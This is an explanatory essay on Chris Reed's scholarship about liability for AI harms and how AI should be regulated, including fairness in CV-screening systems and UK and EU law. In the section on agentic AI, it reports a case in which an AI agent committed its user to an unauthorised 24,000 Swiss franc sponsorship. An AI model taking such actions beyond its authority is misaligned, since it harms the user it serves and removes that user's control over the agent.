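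A human driver would give a different account. She would say that she was below the speed limit and keeping a good lookout because the light was poor. The pedestrian's dark coat was flapping, so she mistook him for a rubbish bag, as any other driver would have done. When she realised her mistake she braked hard, but too late.

Reed and colleagues argue that both accounts are probabilistic. The driver's is too, even though she sounds certain, because a civil court has to decide whether her story is more likely than not to be true. They think hers is the less reliable of the two because it depends on memory, and people who believe they are safe drivers tend to remember accidents in ways that fit that belief.

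This is only half right. If the car's log is accurate, the software certainly gave a probability of 0.82 to a plastic bag at that moment. That figure corresponds to how sure the driver felt that she was looking at a bag. Whether to believe her is a separate question, which corresponds to whether the log is accurate and the XAI model describes the software correctly. Here the comparison works, since Reed and colleagues admit that such a model is a simplified best guess. Both accounts are uncertain, but 0.82 and 0.91 do not measure how reliable the accounts are, which is what a court would worry about.

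At 0.82 there was almost one chance in five that the object was not a plastic bag, and the car kept going. Someone at the manufacturer presumably chose how sure the software had to be before braking, and the pedestrian's lawyer would want to ask why, a question that the driver's story doesn't raise. Courts have long experience of judging what a careful driver notices, but almost none of judging what a careful engineer should choose here. Reed and colleagues thought judges could develop suitable standards over several hundred decisions about crashes, but conceded that people might not want to live with the uncertainty in the meantime.

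The paper is also dated in one respect. An Asimov explanation is now easy to get, because chatbots give reasons for their answers. But those reasons may be no more accurate than a driver's memory, and it is harder to tell whether to believe them.

### Generative and agentic AI

Queen Mary lists two further papers by Reed on responsibility for AI. *Responsibility for Generative AI Services*, written with Grieman, is about systems that produce text, images and other material. *Autonomy, Responsibility and Agentic AI* appeared in the *Journal of Business Law*. Agentic AI carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

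AI agents make it harder to start by finding a responsible person. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He had not authorised this, and the developer could hardly have foreseen this particular purchase. Yao accepts that Lior's general test of foreseeability can establish that someone owed a duty, but doubts that it can divide the fault between user and developer. Yao would have courts search the log for the point where the agent departed from its task. Padovan and colleagues wanted their recorder to serve a similar purpose.

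### Should an injured person have to prove fault?

Baris Soyer and Andrew Tettenborn, law professors at Swansea, think negligence law produces the wrong result for AI. They read current law as making nobody liable unless a human should have noticed that something was wrong. A mining company is liable if its safety officer carelessly misses a danger, but it may not be if it carefully chose software that misses the same danger, even though the injured miner is no less deserving of compensation.

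Where Soyer and Tettenborn's scheme still requires fault, courts would ask whether the AI's decision would have been negligent if a person had made it. If so, the business responsible would pay even if none of its staff was careless. Padovan and colleagues expected early courts to take a similar shortcut, but Soyer and Tettenborn believe it needs legislation because English law has no concept of a negligent machine.

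They would impose liability for injury and death without requiring proof of fault. Such harm can be catastrophic and victims are less likely to have insurance, whereas insurers bring most claims for damaged property. People also find it increasingly hard to avoid AI that controls traffic, medical devices or dangerous workplaces. Since the law already imposes strict liability when a defective product injures someone, they see a strong case for doing the same with defective AI.

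The claimant could sue the business that used the AI, the business that supplied it, or both. The claimant would have to show that the AI had failed to do what people could reasonably expect of it, and that this had made harm more likely. Failures that developed as the system learned would count too. In the swerving example, a car that took the safest available course would not be defective, and the claim would still be against the driver who provoked the swerve. The new regime would not cover the lock's owner for the theft or the damage to his house, but it would cover him if the fire burned him.

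For injuries, Soyer and Tettenborn have the better case. Recorders, forensic teams and XAI experts make sense after a fatal crash, but someone with a broken wrist can't pay for them. Strict liability would at least remove the argument about who was careful. Soyer and Tettenborn weaken their scheme, though, by keeping the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, which developers of learning systems would surely plead. They also disagree with Reed less than it seems, because Padovan and colleagues offered their method for deciding cases until legislators make new rules for AI.

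### The law in late 2026

English courts have decided few cases on harm from AI. The nearest thing to an answer on who is liable is a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, published on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement is not binding. Its main conclusion, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), is that established principles of English law are sufficient. AI has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable, and negligence will be the main basis for claims where there is no contract.

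The Taskforce expected causation to be one of the hardest issues, but it thought that experts could often help by rerunning a system with different prompts. Where proof is impossible, it saw no reason why courts could not draw on *Fairchild*, an asbestos case in which scientists could not identify which exposure had caused the claimant's cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough that a defendant had materially increased the risk.

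All this is close to Reed's position, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* does not name him among its drafters or consulted experts, so the agreement is not evidence that he influenced it. The Law Society welcomed the statement, but Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* reported that some uncertainties still needed government action.

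One gap is in strict liability. The Taskforce thinks the 1987 Act covers only tangible products, which would include the face-recognition lock but not most chatbots. The Law Commission's *Product liability* terms of reference (2025) describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. Pinsent Masons reported that the commission is considering whether to extend the Act to downloadable software. The commission's consultation paper, summarised in its *Product liability*, proposes to keep the producer's existing defences, with updates for digital products, and to allow up to 25 years for claims about harm that stays hidden.

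The EU has moved faster, with a new Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect or causal link in some cases, if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the directive, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, but the EU has withdrawn it, as AIhub noted. Someone injured by newly sold software may therefore soon have an easier claim in an EU country than in England.

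## How does he think AI should be regulated?

Reed thinks existing courts and regulators should handle most problems with AI, and that new rules should be made only where those institutions fail. In 2018 he opposed a general AI regulator and wanted advance explanations only in exceptional cases. Since then he has worked on one of the hardest cases, unfair decisions about people. He proposes making developers justify what they have done to keep their systems fair.

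### The case for waiting

In *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?*, an article in a Royal Society journal, Reed (2018) gave three reasons for not creating a general AI regulator. First, nobody could yet foresee the risks, so lawmakers would be basing rules on guesses. Second, laws made in advance of a technology had a poor record, which he had documented in "How to Make Bad Law" and his other work on the internet. Third, a general regulator would need to understand activities as varied as reading scans, steering cars and deciding who gets a loan.

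He preferred to rely on existing law to hold people responsible for each activity, and to add rules where AI clearly created a risk that this law could not handle. This was the "masterly inactivity" he had written about in 2007, and he thought it would work better than "a rush to regulate in ignorance".

Reed's argument that AI's uses are too varied for one general regulator has held up best. He expected medicine to adapt piecemeal, and it largely has. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* says the UK's medicines regulator is reforming its existing rules on software used as a medical device. In the same report, bowel surgeons set out how their specialty should use AI, drawing on knowledge that a general regulator would have had to learn.

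The argument that lawmakers understand AI's risks too poorly to regulate it is weaker than it was. In January 2026 a UK minister told the House of Lords that the government had built a "much deeper and more practical understanding" of AI risks, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records. But he also said that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five years. If lawmakers must wait until they understand the risks of a technology that keeps changing, they may never regulate it.

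### When should developers explain a system in advance?

Reed thought existing law could usually deal with AI if producers explained how their systems made decisions. An ex post explanation, given after a failure, is enough when the aim is to compensate a victim. An ex ante explanation, given before anyone uses the system, is harder to provide, and requiring one may rule out some technologies. He would require one only where AI threatened fundamental rights or where the public needed reassurance that it was safe.

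Reed used two contrasting cases. In the first, a hospital wants to use software to predict which pneumonia patients are likely to die, so that it can treat the others at home. He would exclude neural networks, which learn by adjusting many internal weights and are hard to interpret.

American researchers met this problem in the 1990s. Their neural network was the most accurate model they tried, but a simpler model trained on the same records had learned a rule, which people could read, that treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Asthmatic patients had done well because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent them home. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and the researchers could not tell what else it had learned, so they decided not to use it on patients.

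Reed's other case is FLARM, a collision-warning device for gliders and light aircraft. Each device broadcasts its aircraft's position and predicted path by radio, compares them with those of nearby aircraft and warns the pilot of a likely collision. Reed would allow it without an explanation of how it makes its predictions.

The distinction makes sense because the two systems' errors have different consequences. A pilot who gets no warning can still look out of the window, as pilots did before they had the device, while a patient whom the software wrongly sends home loses the treatment that would have saved her. But pilots may look out less carefully once they trust the device, so the difference is smaller than it first appears.

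If a hospital excludes neural networks, the less accurate model it uses instead will misjudge other patients. The hospital could instead test the network by changing only whether a patient has asthma and checking whether the predicted risk falls. That would expose the asthma error, but only if someone thought to look for it. The case for exclusion therefore depends on how many errors nobody would think to test for. Excluding neural networks is also a much bigger demand now than in 2018, since most current AI uses them.

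### Why is there no formula for fairness?

Reed spent a sabbatical in 2022 and 2023 studying whether the law could require AI to be fair or reasonable. According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Queen Mary's notice for his first seminar, the law imposes such duties on people without defining them because it assumes that everyone has an innate sense of what they mean. A programmer can't build software from that assumption.

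In his seminar slides, *Open-textured regulatory obligations for AI*, Reed (2022) separated fair procedure from fair outcomes. The law defines fair procedure quite well. The decision-maker must be impartial, have the necessary facts and let the person affected put her case. Reed thought these requirements would be fairly easy to build into AI. Fair outcomes are much harder, and computer scientists usually deal with them by comparing ratios between groups.

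His example was a system that scores job applicants' CVs and selects everyone above a minimum mark for interview. It selects 18% of white applicants and 16% of non-white applicants, but 24% of men and 10% of women. If there were 1,000 applicants, half of them white and half of them men, the system would select 170 people, of whom 90 would be white and 80 non-white, and 120 would be men and 50 women.

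The employer could remove the gap between the sexes by interviewing the best 85 men and the best 85 women. This would add 35 women and drop 35 men. If 28 of the added women and 15 of the dropped men were white, the employer would interview 103 white applicants and 67 non-white ones, and the racial gap would grow from 2 percentage points to about 7. Someone has to decide which gap matters more, or accept a compromise between them.

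Equal ratios can also conflict with accuracy. If the job requires a licence that 100 of the men and 50 of the women hold, a system that makes no mistakes will select 20% of men and 10% of women. It could equalise those rates only by picking people without a licence or rejecting people with one. Carnegie Mellon University, describing a book on AI ethics, also says that measures of fairness are often incompatible with each other.

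Reed's deeper objection is that people disagree about what anyone deserves. An employer might reward ability, effort or success against the odds, and might give more credit for a high score to someone with little schooling. The answer also varies with circumstances. Reed suggested that effort may earn a larger share in good times, while poverty counts for more in a famine. The developer who chooses what to measure and the people who label the examples the system learns from have already taken a position on these questions. If past recruiters were unfair, the system will learn to copy them.

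Ratios are still useful, because a system that selects men at 2.4 times the rate of women needs investigating, whatever one's theory of fairness. But Reed argues against treating a good ratio as proof that the decisions are fair.

### Making developers justify their choices

Reed set out his solution in *AI Fairness and Beyond*, which Hart published in 2024. Developers would have to explain and justify what they had done to achieve fairness. Regulators and courts would then judge how well the explanation dealt with the risks of that AI, and whether the AI behaved as the developers said it would, according to the publisher's description on the bookseller Akademika's website.

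In the CV example, the developer might investigate why so few women get interviews and find that the system marks down career breaks, which women take more often. The developer might then remove career breaks from the scoring and find in new tests that the system selects 19% of men and 15% of women. The developer would explain that the remaining gap comes from a licence the job requires. It would also report whether it checked for indirect signs of race, such as a postcode, which the law firm TLT's *AI in motion* gives as an example of a hidden source of bias.

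The regulator might reject this explanation because the developer had not shown that the job really needed the licence. It would expect a fuller answer about a system that screened applicants for thousands of employers than about one that arranged interview times. Even if it accepted the explanation, it could act later if the system went back to selecting 24% of men and 10% of women once employers started using it. The developer's account would then no longer match what the system did, and the regulator could establish that without defining fairness.

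UK law already contains something similar. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer whose selection method puts women at a particular disadvantage must show that the method is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. But the employer normally has to justify the method only after someone brings a claim, and it may know little about how its selection software works. Under Reed's scheme, the people who built the system would provide the justification without waiting for a claim.

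In 2022 he was considering a different duty, to use care and skill in trying to achieve fair decisions, with guidelines that a regulator would update regularly. He worried that a detailed list of fairness factors would encourage box-ticking. The duty to explain has an advantage over both because it forces the developer to disclose what it knows.

The weakness is that the regulator must still decide whether a justification is good enough. Reed's account of why nobody can define fairness applies to regulators too, so two of them could read the same explanation and disagree. His three-clause redraft of data protection law had the same problem. Developers unsure of their position would probably go back to box-ticking by copying whatever explanation the regulator last accepted.

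The legal author James Wilson gave *AI Fairness and Beyond* three stars out of five in the Law Society Gazette. He called it an "authoritative contribution" but doubted that regulation was the best way to control AI, since legislation is slow and software easily crosses the borders where national laws stop. He suggested international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, perhaps with certification by outside bodies. Standards can draw on experts from many countries, and businesses may accept them more readily because their drafters work by consensus. Wilson acknowledged that standards lack a means of enforcement equivalent to the law's.

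Another difficulty is that ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, so a company could follow it properly and still sell a CV system that most people would consider unfair. The standard would work better as part of the evidence in a developer's explanation than as a replacement for Reed's scheme. Wilson also thought the most important control might be access to a system's code. Reed's slides suggest looking at training and testing instead, because a machine-learning system gets most of its behaviour from examples.

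### Did he change his mind?

The book seems at first to fit the exception Reed made in 2018. Discrimination in recruitment threatens a fundamental right, so under that exception he could already have demanded an advance explanation of the CV system. He also still dislikes detailed rules, and the book's scheme allows requirements to differ between sectors.

He has changed what he wants explained, though. In 2018 he wanted an explanation of how the AI made its decisions, a requirement that could exclude neural networks. In the book, he wants developers to explain what they did to make the decisions fair. A developer could presumably do that with good test results, even if nobody could follow the network's workings. This requirement is more practical and allows many more systems.

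The scope of his proposal has also grown. Fairness covers more than discrimination, since an employer can treat someone unfairly for reasons unrelated to race, sex or any other legally protected characteristic. In the last chapter Reed considers how far the same model could deal with other problems, including unreliable systems and the use of people's creative work to train AI. If it worked for all of them, the result would be much like general AI regulation, but with one flexible duty instead of a long code. He no longer wants "masterly inactivity" for AI that makes decisions about people.

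### Data trusts, Singapore and the White Paper

Reed had already proposed a new institution in 2019, the data trust, in which an independent steward looks after data from many sources and controls who may use them. Hospitals might use one to share scans with AI developers, for example. Reed and Ng wrote *Data Trusts as an AI Governance Mechanism* in response to the Singapore government's consultation on a draft framework for AI governance. They examined five models that the UK's Open Data Institute had proposed and thought only two were likely to be legally suitable, one based on contracts and the other on a company.

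Reed and Ng recommended using both contracts and a company, with some regulatory oversight and audits to reassure consumers. The contracts could set out what each developer may do with the scans, and the company would be a lasting body to enforce them. The proposal addresses one source of bad AI decisions, the training data, but it can't show whether the finished system is fair.

Singapore has kept to voluntary guidance, publishing its Model Framework in 2019 and later adding AI Verify, a set of tools for testing AI systems. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, found no general AI law there and no sign of one coming. In his 2022 slides, Reed described Singapore's approach as high-level objectives combined with good practice at every stage of development, but warned that it might not work in a different culture. Allen and colleagues give a reason to share his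 doubt: Singapore's government can legislate quickly if companies ignore its guidance, and that threat would be less believable in many other countries.

Queen Mary University of London also lists a paper by Reed called *Evolutionary AI Regulation*, which compares Singapore with the UK. The title suggests that he thinks both countries are developing their rules step by step, the approach he recommended in 2018.

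The same list includes a response by Reed and Keri Grieman to the UK government's White Paper of March 2023. The White Paper left AI to existing regulators and gave them five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. This was close to Reed's 2018 position, but the fairness principle raised the problem he was then studying. *Response to the UK’s March 2023 White Paper*, by other academics at the University of Bristol, disputed that the principles would improve on the existing patchwork of law.

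### The EU's general law

The EU did what Reed had advised against when it passed its AI Act of 2024, a general statute that sorts AI by risk. The Act bans some uses, imposes detailed duties on high-risk ones, requires openness about others and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. According to *Individual safeguards in the era of AI*, it grew out of four principles chosen by an expert group, including fairness.

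Recruitment software is high-risk under the Act. The developer of the CV system would have to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. A rejected applicant could ask the employer to explain AI's role in the decision. None of these duties defines a fair interview rate, so the EU has not solved the problem of definition either. The developer would usually check its own compliance, whereas Reed wants regulators to judge the quality of the explanation.

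The Act's history gives some support to his warning about laws made in advance. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, so legislators had to add some during negotiations. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research, also cites a study that found considerable ambiguities in how the Act's duty of human oversight applies to public bodies.

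The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties on new general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for uses such as recruitment to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company selling a CV system in the EU should check which date now applies.

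### The best case for general rules

Reed's three arguments are strongest against a regulator that supervises every use of AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a narrower, flexible regulator for the UK that would oversee the development of the most advanced AI. Existing regulators deal with AI where people use it. A medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, but it isn't responsible for the general model the tool is built on, which may also serve banks, schools and criminals. A regulator for a handful of developers would not need expertise in all those fields, so Reed's argument from breadth is much weaker against it.

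Lawmakers' ignorance can also be a reason to act. *At the boundary* reports that the law professor Gillian Hadfield argues governments cannot see which advanced models and AI agents exist, and proposes requiring developers to register them. Lawmakers would not have to predict which risks will materialise before requiring registration, and it would help them find out, which somebody has to do if masterly inactivity is to work.

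Reed's work on fairness also gives a strong reason to impose advance duties on AI that makes important decisions about people. He observed that people judge fairness by comparing themselves with others, but that someone may see only the decision about herself. A pedestrian knows when a car has hit her, but a woman whom the CV system rejects doesn't know that it selects men at more than twice the rate, so she has little reason to sue. Liability after the event will miss many such cases, so somebody has to examine the system as a whole. This argument probably explains why Reed's book goes further than his article.

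Lawyers remain divided over how to regulate AI. At a Society for Computers and Law forum at Queen Mary in July 2025, one panel concluded that the law should generally regulate the misuse of technology and that the first step was to match known harms to existing laws. Later that day, according to *Shaping the Shape-Shifters* (Barrio, 2025), Dana Denis-Smith said voluntary codes were insufficient, and Chris Marsden called the UK's current approach "regulatory hallucination", meaning that it only looks like oversight.

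The UK still appears to have no general AI law in late 2026. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most advanced models, but Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that it had not done so. In June 2026 Lord Holmes was still asking the House of Lords for a bill covering all sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His own AI Regulation Bill would create an AI Authority to monitor how well the whole system works (Lord Chris Holmes, *AI Regulation Report 2*, 2025). This body would have a more modest role than one that licenses every AI system, and it could leave medicine to the medicines regulator.

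For now, UK users of the CV system must comply with the Equality Act and with data protection law, which gives people safeguards against important decisions made entirely by computer, including a way to contest them. Other regulators are also using their existing powers. The law firm RPC reports that a review of how advanced AI will affect consumers and retail finance began in January 2026, and that online safety law is being enforced against chatbots. This is largely what Reed recommended in 2018, but it doesn't yet include the duty to explain and justify that he now thinks fairness requires.
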